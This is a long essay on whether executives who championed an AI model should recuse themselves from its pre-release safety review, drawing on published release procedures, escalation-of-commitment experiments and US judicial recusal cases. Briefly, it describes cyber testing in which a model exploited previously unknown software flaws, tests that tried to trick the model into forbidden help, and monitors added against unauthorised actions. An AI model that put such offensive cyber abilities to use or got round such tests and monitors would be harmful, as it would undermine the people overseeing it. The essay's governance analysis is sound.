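# When executives should step back from safety reviews of AI models they championed

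## What recusal means and how an AI model comes to be released

Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a tie to its subject, so that others decide. Judges recuse themselves from cases that involve their relatives, and company directors from contracts in which they have a stake. Developers of advanced AI face the same problem each time they finish a model. Someone inside the company has to judge whether the model is safe enough to release, and the people senior enough to do so are often those who launched the project, funded it or promised it to the public. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put its chief executive, Sam Altman, on its board's new Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). By September, TIME reported, he was leaving the committee, after it had put independent governance at the top of its recommendations.

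A project's champion is anyone who started, sponsored, led or publicly promised it. The term is not a criticism, and a large model will usually have several champions.

### How a release decision runs

In a release decision, a developer decides whether, when and with what safeguards to make a new AI model available to users. Procedures differ between developers, but those published by OpenAI and Anthropic follow much the same sequence. OpenAI's release of a model called Astra in September 2026 illustrates this sequence.

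The developer trains the model and tests it for dangerous abilities, sometimes before it is finished. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the tests cover three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI looks for abilities that could contribute to killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or to causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Staff start with automated tests, having decided in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They can follow these with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. They put the automated results in a Capabilities Report, with notes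 on how to interpret them.

Astra's early results were so strong that OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark of known software flaws, but the testers suspected that it might have seen some of the material in training, so they built a new set for further testing from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. While working through the set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the Critical threshold.

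Meanwhile, other staff build the safeguards and measure how well they work. Their Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. For Astra, the protections included training the model to refuse harmful requests. It refused 91.5% of the time on tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also added monitors to stop unauthorised actions by the model, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

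Both reports then go to a review body, the committee or officer who examines the evidence on a model's risks before the release decision. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of senior staff. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. Its recommendation goes to the final decider, the person or body that decides on release and is not bound by the review body's advice. At OpenAI this is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who also accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and published a summary in its *Safety overview* (2026). The company had chosen to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that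 OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. They inform the board afterwards, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, in which case the board must also approve the report.

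### Where a champion may sit

People in this process supply evidence, give advice, or make decisions. A model's champion can have any of these three jobs, and the problem this creates depends on the job.

Supplying evidence can affect a release decision, even though it seems the most modest of the three roles and a champion in it may never cast a vote. Testers choose how hard to push a model, and one that looks harmless under light testing may look less so when given better tools. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A manager who ends testing early therefore gets a more reassuring report, even if no one falsifies anything. In July 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that a single executive would take charge of both research and safety teams at OpenAI. *OpenAI folds safety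 into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described the same merger. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). These reports are not evidence that anyone distorted a test result, but the merger does mean that one person could be responsible for both a model's progress and the people who measure its dangers.

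An adviser turns evidence that others have gathered into a recommendation. A champion on the review body can influence the choice between release and further testing, which may determine whether a commercial product launches this month or next quarter. The final decision-maker can overrule good advice. Chief executives hold or share that role at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a chief executive is also likely to be the person who has talked most in public about the coming model.

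It matters who applies the thresholds, because applying them takes judgement. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and its test for release is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no number attached to "sufficiently". Anthropic wrote of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that ruling out one of its risk thresholds now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does add some discipline, since the company writes down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what might later overturn that view. But two competent people could read the same file and disagree, and an outsider cannot easily learn who made the judgement. OpenAI's three announcements about Astra attribute every judgement to "we" and name no reviewer or decision-maker.

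### What makes a conflict of interest

The standard vocabulary for conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where doctors who take money from drug companies also run the trials of their drugs. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement, and favours to friends or colleagues. Most of these are respectable and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

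In a release decision, the primary interest is a sound judgement of the model's risks. The champion's secondary interests might be a bonus, a promotion, loyalty to the team, or the wish not to have been wrong in public.

On this definition the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has any effect. Finding that an executive has a conflict describes their situation, not their character, and a record of never being swayed doesn't remove it. The National Academies give practical reasons for not examining motives case by case. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Judging the decision by its results is not enough either, because even competent judges may be unable to assess it until the damage has occurred. That last reason applies with some force to an AI model, because the review is meant to prevent the model's worst possible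 harms.

Conflict-of-interest policies focus on money because, according to the committee, it is easier to count and regulate fairly than other interests, not because it corrupts more. This focus is a problem for AI developers, because everyone in the review may own shares in the company. If so, credit for the model sets the champion apart, and a register of holdings doesn't record that.

A person who must choose between two legitimate duties has a conflict of obligation, not a conflict of interest. Astra's cyber skills could help defenders find flaws and also help attackers exploit them, and an executive who weighs one against the other is doing their job. Recusal would not help, because whoever took over would face the same choice.

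### Recusal and the measures people confuse with it

Suppose a research director led the training of a model, owns shares in the company and sits on its review body. Recusal is one of several ways to address this conflict of interest.

An executive who championed a model could disclose her tie to it and still take part in the decision as before, leaving her colleagues to work out how far to discount what she tells them. She could also abstain, which means only that she does not vote. She may still have read the papers, argued in the meeting and made her preference known. On some bodies, voting is also only a small part of a member's influence. At OpenAI, for example, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes any final decision the group needs.

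She could divest, that is, sell her shares. This would remove her financial conflict of interest, but she would still have a conflict from having led the project.

The company could instead separate the roles permanently, so that nobody who builds models sits on the review body. This arrangement does not depend on anyone noticing a tie in a particular case. Altman's departure from the SSC was of this kind, since he gave up his seat entirely rather than stepping aside for one model. The drawback is that the review body also loses the research director's knowledge when it reviews models she didn't work on.

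Recusal is narrower than separation and goes further than disclosure or abstention. The director gives up her part in the decision on this model, others decide it, and she returns for the next one. (In court usage, "recusal" strictly means a judge's own withdrawal and "disqualification" means removal by statute or on a party's motion, but lawyers often use the two interchangeably.) A workable rule has to specify what she may still do while recused. She probably knows the model better than anyone, so the reviewers may want her to answer questions but not to be present when they deliberate. The rule also has to name a substitute decider, the person or body that makes the decision when the usual final decider steps aside. A committee can carry on without one member, but if a chief executive with sole authority steps aside, nobody is left to make the decision unless the rule names a substitute.

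Which step the person leaves also matters. Altman left the committee that oversees safety decisions, but under the framework OpenAI published the following year, the chief executive still makes the release decision.

### Judging one's own cause

Recusal is based on an old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which means that nobody should be judge in their own cause. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, cites the Roman law code of Justinian as its classic statement and Bonham's Case of 1610 as its leading English precedent. That case concerned a college of physicians with statutory power to punish unlicensed practice, and the court held that the college could not be both judge and party. James Madison later extended the idea from courts to politics, arguing in the Federalist Papers that a majority voting for its own advantage is judging its own cause.

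An AI developer that reviews its own product is in much the same position as that college, and changing who makes the decision does not fix this. If the chief executive steps aside and the head of finance decides instead, the head of finance has not promised the model to anyone but still works for a company that wants to sell it. Even independent directors, who are not employees and have no ties judged able to compromise them, are responsible for the organisation whose product is under review. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, wrote in a passage quoted by TIME that without external oversight, "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable".

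Outsiders already play some part, but mostly without the power to decide. When Anthropic commits to outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. They comment on the report but do not approve the release. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed plans for federal testing in the United States. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, while the government could block or reverse one under Anthropic's plan. Giving the government that power would come closer to the maxim than any internal rule can.

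Internal rules may still be useful. Vermeule calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth". Sometimes no impartial decider exists, and sometimes using one would sacrifice too much expertise or too much of the institution's energy. He advises asking whether a given conflict is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

Applied to a release decision, that advice separates two problems. As long as the decision stays inside the company, everyone who could make it shares the company's interest in the outcome, and no recusal will change that. The champion also has a personal stake in the particular model, which other people in the company do not share to the same degree. The company can keep that stake out of the decision through recusal, though it loses some of what the champion knows. It then has to decide who should step back from gathering the evidence, giving advice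 or making the final decision, and who should take their place.

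## How commitment to a project distorts judgement of its risks

An executive who champions a model can have a personal stake in it without owning shares in the company, partly because of the work that championing involves. Schwenk (1985), in *The Manipulation of Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Creation of Commitment*, describes winning other people's commitment as an essential function of leadership, since a venture needs their money and effort before anyone knows whether it will succeed. The leader has to give them reasons for confidence. Schwenk cites a 1980 experiment by Koriat and colleagues, in which people who considered the reasons for a choice they had made became more overconfident that it was correct. A research director who has spent a year telling staff, investors and journalists why a model will be safe and useful has gone over those reasons many times.

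She also has something to lose by changing her mind. If the review finds the model too dangerous to release, she may have to accept that she backed the wrong design or promised it too soon. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for people's tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because they chose it. According to *Vicarious entrapment*, the usual explanation is self-justification: people want to think well of themselves, bad news about an earlier decision threatens that, and investing more lets them keep hoping they were right.

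### Staw's experiment and its replications

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw tested this idea on 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes and repeats his design. Each student played a financial officer at a company with two divisions. Some students chose which division should receive $10 million, while others read that another officer had already chosen. All then saw five years of results. In some versions the chosen division had returned to profit while the other declined, and in the rest these results were reversed. The students then split another $20 million between the divisions. Staw measured commitment by how much went to the division that had received the first investment.

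Students who had made the first choice themselves gave that division more, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). Students also gave more to a failing division than to a recovering one, and they gave the most when they had chosen the failing division themselves. The experiment became a classic because of that last result, although the statistical evidence for it (p = 0.019) was weaker than for the effect of responsibility alone.

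Dhanda and colleagues preregistered their plan and repeated the experiment with 400 online participants. The table gives the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants put into the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | Division recovered | Division kept declining |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.49m | $8.41m |
| Another officer | $9.02m | $6.99m |

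Responsibility again increased commitment, by 0.41 of a standard deviation, but the rest of Staw's pattern did not replicate. Participants gave less to a failing division than to a recovering one, and the effect of having chosen the division was no stronger when it failed. Even those whose own choice had failed moved most of the money elsewhere. They moved $1.42 million less than participants who had inherited the choice, but Dhanda and colleagues do not report statistical support for that difference.

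This replication found only a moderate attachment to one's own choice, whether the news was good or bad. That is much less dramatic than putting more money into a failing project, but it could still determine whether a model is released when the evidence on its safeguards is evenly balanced.

Another replication, by Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021), found no such effect. They gave a Polish translation of Staw's case to 365 people. Participants put more money into the more successful division, and it made no difference who had chosen it first (p = 0.828). The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. One change in procedure may be relevant. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, and the Polish team left this out because they thought it confused two different effects.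 Champions justify their projects constantly, so it would be useful to know whether justifying a choice causes the bias, but neither replication tested that separately.

In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) studied the question using the methods of experimental economics. They found that people responded differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment. Responsibility may therefore matter only under some conditions, which would help explain why the replications disagree.

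*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, of what causes escalation of commitment. *The psychology of project termination*, which draws on that review, lists the causes researchers have examined most closely as money already spent, self-justification, and closeness to completion. I would put more weight on the replications, because a pool of published studies can overstate an effect if journals prefer positive results. By the time a model reaches its release review, the company has already paid for the training and has little left to do except release it, so past spending and closeness to completion affect everyone at the company. Of the three causes, only self-justification applies particularly to the executive who championed the model, and only that one could be removed by her recusal.

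People may keep investing in a project they chose because they prefer it, rather than to justify having chosen it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who choose an option usually prefer it, whereas a group who inherit it will include some who would have chosen differently. On their account, this difference in preference explains the apparent effect of being responsible for the choice, and people who inherit a project they already favour reinvest much as those who chose it do. If they are right, replacing the director who launched a model with a colleague who always favoured it would do very little to reduce the bias.

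There is some evidence on remedies, most of it discouraging. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2022 test by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt of whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and reports mixed results. Another entry, *Deescalation strategies*, reports a failed attempt to reproduce earlier findings that people escalate less when they are held accountable for how they decide. A developer therefore can't assume that a champion will judge well just because she has to explain her decision afterwards.

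### Bankers and their bad loans

Executives may not behave like students dividing imaginary money. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) looked for the same behaviour in senior managers at 132 California banks over nine years. A bank that doubts whether a borrower will repay makes a provision, counting some of the expected loss against its profits. If it gives up hope of repayment, it writes the loan off. Either step amounts to admitting that the loan was a mistake, and the researchers predicted that managers who had not been in charge when the bank made the loan would find this easier to admit.

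The data fitted the prediction. Executive turnover predicted both provisions and write-offs, but neither predicted turnover, which helps to rule out the alternative explanation that banks were sacking managers because of bad loans.

Of the available evidence, this probably comes closest to the situation of an AI developer's executives, because it concerns experienced people deciding whether to acknowledge a risk that their organisation has already taken on. But the researchers did not assign new managers to banks at random, and a new manager has her own reasons to recognise losses in her first year, since they look like her predecessor's fault and any later recovery looks like her achievement.

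*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, 2018) studies Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, so the bank's performance could not have caused the change. The new chiefs raised provisions for bad loans and cut lending, and bank share prices then fell. Sarkar finds that these results cannot be explained by evergreening, in which the old chiefs would have hidden losses by lending more to borrowers in trouble. He instead emphasises how little newcomers know about a bank's risks, which are hard to see from outside and can change quickly. A new chief executive may cut lending because she cannot yet tell the good loans from the bad.

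The two studies agree that new people are more cautious but disagree about why. Someone who takes over the decision might delay a model because she notices a danger that its champion had explained away, or because she doesn't understand the model well enough to dismiss a danger that isn't real. A company may want the extra caution in either case when the possible harm is very large, but it shouldn't assume that all of it reflects better judgement.

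### Reading the same file differently

Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments on people who had just received negative feedback about a decision, and found no bias in the information they looked for. If an executive who championed a model judges its risks too kindly, the distortion would therefore have to come later, when she decides what the information means. A rule that only ensures that she reads every test report would not prevent this.

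The best-known evidence for this comes from bargaining experiments. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of people played the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both read the same case file, guessed what a judge had awarded, and then tried to settle. They earned a bonus if their guess was accurate, which gave them a reason to be honest. The plaintiffs still guessed substantially higher than the defendants.

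In one version, the researchers changed only the order of events. When participants learned their role before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their role had apparently affected how they read the file. Babcock and Loewenstein call this a self-serving bias, and it can occur even when people are honest and fully informed. An executive who championed a model always has that role before she reads the safety results. She may see Astra's 91.5% refusal rate as strong, while a colleague new to the project would wonder about the 8.5% of requests it did not refuse.

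Warning an executive about this bias may not correct it. Babcock and Loewenstein found that telling negotiators about the bias did not change how often they settled, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. This exercise takes little effort, and a developer could require it of any champion who supplies evidence to a review, whatever the developer decides about recusal.

Warnings about bias probably fail because people think they apply to somebody else. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked Stanford students how prone they were to several common biases. The students rated themselves as less prone than both the average American and their own classmates. In a further study, the researchers told participants that people tend to rate themselves too favourably, but most still insisted that their own ratings were accurate. Pronin's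 explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, where they can't notice bias.

Given these findings, an executive who championed a model is a poor judge of whether she should step back from its safety review. Self-serving bias can distort how she reads the evidence, and the blind spot keeps her from noticing. If the company asks whether she can be objective, she will sincerely say yes, even if she is biased. Her colleagues are better placed to judge, but the same research suggests that people readily find bias in others, so they may overstate hers, especially if they are competing for her job. It seems safer to base the decision on facts that anyone can check, such as who proposed the project or announced its release date.

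### The case for trusting the champion

Persistence is often the right decision. Most difficult projects look like failures at some point, and a manager who gave up whenever that happened would finish few of them. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as continuing with a project that fails, from errors of omission, such as abandoning one that would have succeeded. Holding back a model for no good reason can be an error of omission, and companies tend to notice these only when a competitor succeeds with something similar. Because research on escalation concentrates on failing projects, it can make persistence look more foolish than it is.

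Economists have also argued that escalation can be rational for the manager. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) explains it by reputation and private information. A manager who drops a project reveals that she chose badly, so she may prefer to continue. I don't think this does much to support letting a champion take part in the safety review, because if continuing protects her reputation at the company's expense, she has the kind of conflict of interest that recusal is meant to handle.

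A better argument against recusal is that a champion may be confident because she knows things that are not in the reports, such as which alarming test result came from a faulty setup. Drexler and Schoar, in *Do Relationships Matter*, show that losing this sort of knowledge can do harm. When a bank's loan officer went on leave, the officer's borrowers were less likely to get new loans and more likely to miss payments or default. These effects were smaller when the bank expected the absence. That suggests a developer should arrange any recusal early enough for the champion to pass on what she knows.

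Staw's original experiment tested students, so its results may not apply to executives, but some recent work suggests that experience does not guarantee detachment. Nickel and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers. Those who had once dropped a promising project too early expected to feel more regret if they did so again, and this made the ones who focus on potential gains more likely to persist with a failing project. An AI executive who once delayed a model and watched a competitor release a similar one might react in the same way. Nickel and colleagues also summarise a 2022 study by Kier and colleagues, in which a team's recommendation made people more willing to persist with losing projects, especially if they were experienced entrepreneurs.

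### From failing investments to dangerous models

The evidence gives a developer reason to expect that a champion will favour her own project, probably by a modest amount, without noticing it, but it does not show how large this bias would be in a release decision. None of these researchers studied the executives of AI developers. In nearly all of this research, the bad news is that a project is losing money, whereas in a safety review it may be that the model works extremely well. When Astra broke into software through previously unknown flaws, the result was both a warning about its dangers and a triumph for the people who built it. Escalation experiments do not show how a champion weighs a result like that. She might be slower than others to see the danger, or she might see it first because she has followed the model's progress more closely than anyone.

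A developer could test with little effort whether a model's champions underestimate its risks. Before each review meets, it could ask the champions and some equally qualified staff from other projects to read the same reports and separately write down how likely they think the safeguards are to fail. After several models, the developer would know whether champions tend to give lower estimates, and in time it could compare the estimates with what happened after release.

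## Which ties oblige a decision-maker to step aside

A recusal rule must specify which facts about a person oblige her to step aside. Courts have worked these out in great detail, partly because litigants who expect to lose have a reason to challenge the judge. Federal judges in the United States follow 28 U.S.C. § 455, which sets a general test and lists specific ties.

Under the general test, a judge must withdraw from any proceeding in which "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". A judge who feels certain of his own fairness may still have to withdraw, because the test depends on what other people could reasonably doubt.

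The listed ties disqualify a judge without any such argument. The strictest rule concerns money. A judge must withdraw if he knows that he, his spouse or a minor child living with him has a financial interest in one of the parties, "however small". One share is enough, although shares held through a mutual fund don't count unless he helps manage the fund. He must also withdraw if a close relative is a party, a lawyer in the case or a likely witness. A judge who used to be a private lawyer cannot hear a matter he worked on, and one who used to be a government lawyer cannot hear a case in which he acted as counsel or adviser, or expressed an opinion on its merits. A judge also cannot sit if he has personal knowledge of disputed facts.

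The parties cannot waive a listed tie, but they can waive a doubt that arises only under the general test, provided the judge has first disclosed the reason for it on the record.

Much of this list would not work inside an AI developer. The definition of a financial interest includes being an "active participant in the affairs of a party", which describes every employee. The rule on earlier involvement fits better, since an executive who has told investors that a model's safeguards will hold has, in the statute's terms, expressed an opinion on the merits. The ban on personal knowledge fits only in part, because reviewers need what the champion knows. Courts object to such knowledge because nobody can test it by cross-examination. A champion who answers questions in front of the reviewers meets that objection, but it still applies if she relies on private impressions when she votes.

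### The prosecutor who became the judge

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) deals with the most serious kind of earlier involvement. In 1986 Ronald Castille, the district attorney of Philadelphia, read a page-and-a-half memo from a prosecutor who wanted the death penalty for a murder defendant, Terrance Williams, and wrote at the bottom, "Approved to proceed on the death penalty." The jury sentenced Williams to death. Almost thirty years later a lower court found that the trial prosecutor had suppressed evidence, and it ordered a new sentencing hearing. The state appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was now chief justice. He refused to step aside, gave no reason, and joined his colleagues in reinstating the sentence.

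The US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that Castille should have withdrawn. It ruled that a judge must do so if he earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" in the defendant's case. Pennsylvania argued that Castille had performed a brief administrative act as head of a large office. The majority answered that the prosecution could not have sought a death sentence without his approval, and that he had claimed credit for such sentences when he ran for judicial office. Newspapers reported him saying during that campaign that he had "sent 45 people to death rows". The majority also held that he had to withdraw despite the passage of time and the number of other people who had worked on the case.

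It also did not matter that the Pennsylvania court was unanimous and did not need his vote. Judges deliberate in private, so nobody can tell how much one of them influenced the others, and a lopsided result may only mean that he was persuasive. The same reasoning counts against letting an executive who championed a model sit through its safety review and then abstain.

### The board that investigated and decided

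In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed a state medical board to both investigate a doctor and rule on his case. Wisconsin's medical examining board suspected Duane Larkin of practising under a false name, letting an unlicensed physician operate, and splitting fees. It investigated him at a closed hearing, then planned a second hearing at which the same members would decide whether to suspend his licence. Larkin objected that they could not fairly judge charges arising from their own investigation.

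The Court presumed that officials who judge cases are honest, and held that investigating a matter does not by itself disqualify anyone from deciding it. A judge who signs an arrest warrant, for example, may later try the suspect. A finding of probable cause means only that the evidence justifies going further, so the board could clear Larkin after a full hearing without admitting that it had been wrong to investigate.

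Both opinions address the risk that a person becomes "psychologically wedded" to an earlier position and avoids seeming to have erred. The justices accepted this risk for the Wisconsin board but not for Castille. The difference lies largely in whether a change of mind would have meant overturning one's own decision. A footnote in *Withrow* distinguishes officials who review their own earlier decisions, and notes that the board never had to do that. Castille was asked to disturb a sentence that he had authorised.

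Chief Justice John Roberts disputed this in his dissent in *Williams*. The appeal concerned withheld evidence and a missed deadline, he wrote, and Castille had never taken a position on either. Ruling for Williams would not have implied that it was wrong to seek the death penalty. His logic is hard to fault, but it takes little account of how people defend their work. The lower court had accused Castille's former subordinate of misconduct, and the majority thought Castille could hardly avoid seeing that as criticism of his own leadership.

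Advocating for one side can also oblige a decision-maker to step aside. In a campaign-finance case, Justice Clint Bolick (2017) held for the Arizona Supreme Court that an official who issued the initial finding of a violation and took part personally in the prosecution may not then make a final decision that courts will review only lightly. According to the Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Supreme Court backs Horne in challenge to $400,000 campaign fine*, Bolick said that the official could have made both the initial and the final decision if she had not taken an active role in the prosecution in between.

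### Which case the sponsoring executive resembles

When an executive approves the training of a new model, her position is closer to that of the Wisconsin board. She has decided that the project is worth attempting, and a later finding that the model is too dangerous to release would not contradict that decision. The head of a testing team who orders more tests after an alarming score is in the same position.

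Few sponsors stop there. Over the following year the executive may fight for the project's share of computing power, defend it to the company's directors and tell customers when to expect it. By the time of the review she has become its advocate, and refusing to approve the model would undo something she has worked for in public. She then resembles Castille more than she resembles the board, even if she has never formally ruled on the model's safety.

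Executives talk about AI constantly, so it matters whether a public statement expresses a general view or prejudges a particular decision. The Supreme Court once let federal trade commissioners hear a case although some of them had already said that the pricing system at issue was illegal. In another case, which the justices in *Withrow* mentioned without endorsing, an appeals court objected to a commissioner whose speech showed that he had partly made up his mind about a pending matter. By that distinction, an executive can still take part in a review after saying that powerful models can be released safely, but not after saying that a particular model will be out by September, because that prejudges the decision in front of her.

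The comparison is limited because these cases protect a person whom the state wants to punish, and they set only a constitutional minimum. A company can ask for more, as the Wisconsin board did. After a lower court ruled against it, the board began assigning each new case to one member for investigation and kept the others away from that work until they had to decide the case.

### Judging the position instead of the person

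A rule also has to settle whether anyone must show that the decision-maker is biased. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey, a coal company, to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton, who owned a smaller competitor, and his companies. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin win a seat on the court that would hear it, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused three times to step aside, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict.

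Benjamin said he had searched his motives and found no bias. Without questioning his sincerity, the Supreme Court asked whether the average judge in his position would be likely to stay neutral, and held by five votes to four that the risk of bias was too great. The majority looked at facts that outsiders could verify: the size of the spending compared with everyone else's, its apparent effect on the election, and its timing, since the appeal was already foreseeable. A developer can use the same test by asking whether the average executive who had promised this model would be likely to judge it neutrally.

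Roberts also dissented here, because he thought the standard was too loose to give judges enough guidance on when to withdraw. The complaint has some merit for a company, where people would argue over an open-ended test before every launch. But nothing in section 455's list resembles Benjamin's debt to a party's chief executive. A list can settle ordinary cases quickly, and a general test is still useful for ties that the list's drafters did not foresee.

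### Who rules on recusal

Castille and Benjamin each ruled on their own recusal. Castille also refused to refer the request to the full court. Two of Benjamin's colleagues did step aside. One had been photographed on holiday with Massey's chief executive on the French Riviera, and the other had publicly criticised that executive. Benjamin, as acting chief justice, then chose their replacements. The majority in *Caperton* recognised the problem with letting the person accused of bias be the only one who finds the facts.

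Federal judges' shareholdings provide a larger test of self-policing, in which the tie is clear. Since 1974, federal law has barred judges from hearing cases that involve a company in which they or their immediate family own any stock, according to the ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*. Under Section 455, judges should also keep informed about their own holdings. Yet in 2021 the Wall Street Journal identified 685 cases that 131 judges had heard despite such a holding. The judges heard these cases between 2010 and 2018, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judges Failed to Recuse in Hundreds of Cases*, a post on a law professors' blog. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2021) law library's summary adds that about two-thirds of federal district judges disclosed individual stocks, and nearly one in five of those judges had heard at least one case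 involving those stocks. After the newspaper contacted the judges, 56 of them arranged to notify the parties in 329 lawsuits.

The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases* reports that about two-thirds of the rulings favoured the judge's financial interest. This doesn't prove that the judges' shares swayed them, since large companies may win most such rulings anyway. Northeastern University's *Federal judges’ financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system* recounts that Chief Justice Roberts blamed "inadequate ethics training" in his annual review. Poor training may explain oversights, but *Justice Roberts gets it wrong*, by the government ethics campaign group CREW, points out that 61 judges traded a party's shares during the case.

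Whatever the cause, these judges missed a tie they had listed on their own disclosure forms, and it took outsiders comparing the forms with court records to find it. Champions would be applying a vaguer rule to themselves, with less chance that anyone would discover a missed tie. In court, an opposing party can ask the judge to withdraw, although government lawyers need a senior official's written approval to do so under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Judicial Disqualification* rules. A release review has no opposing party. The people whom a dangerous model might harm do not take part, and the employees who do would have to challenge an executive who may control their careers.

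The company should have someone other than the executive decide whether she must step aside. She can declare her ties to the model, and a designated officer can compare her declaration with project records, public statements and pay agreements.

### A fixed list for AI research review

One proposal from AI research relies entirely on checkable facts. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to set up a confidential panel of five to seven people. It would examine evidence for safety claims that is too dangerous to publish. A member would have to step aside for any of the following:

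- co-authorship within the past five years
- a funding relationship with the submitting organisation, current or within the past 24 months
- shares in it beyond what an ordinary index fund would hold
- an immediate family member who works there

Members would declare their ties in writing at the start of each review cycle and confirm them when they receive a paper. The panel's published statement would record who had stepped aside.

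The list is much like section 455, including its exception for diversified funds. Its time limits are new and make the rule easy to apply, but the figures are somewhat arbitrary, and a co-author from six years ago may still be a close friend. The limits also seem to conflict with *Williams*, where the tie was no weaker after three decades. The two are compatible because ties to people and organisations fade, while an earlier decision in the same case remains that person's decision. For a release decision, recusal should probably apply to a particular model rather than for a set period, so an executive who championed one model should be free to review the next unless its safety case relies on her earlier work.

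The proposal also shows why self-assessment is not enough. Panel members would receive papers without the authors' names, so they could not tell whether they had written with those authors before. Someone who knows the names of both the authors and the panel members would have to check.

The list doesn't cover advocacy. A professor with no funding from a developer and no relatives or co-authors there could spend a year praising its model and still sit on the panel. The gap would be worse inside a developer, because every employee has the listed funding tie.

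### Marks of championing

A company therefore needs criteria that relate to the particular model. Two old cases about village mayors, both retold in *Caperton*, help to judge how serious a tie is. One mayor tried people for possessing alcohol and received extra pay only if he convicted them. The Supreme Court disqualified him even though the amounts were small, around $12 a case. It also disqualified a mayor who received nothing personally, but whose fines went into town funds for which he was responsible. In a later case, the justices held that a slight financial interest that many judges might share was too remote to matter. By analogy, an executive would have to step aside over a payment that depends on this model's release, but not over ordinary company shares, which most reviewers own.

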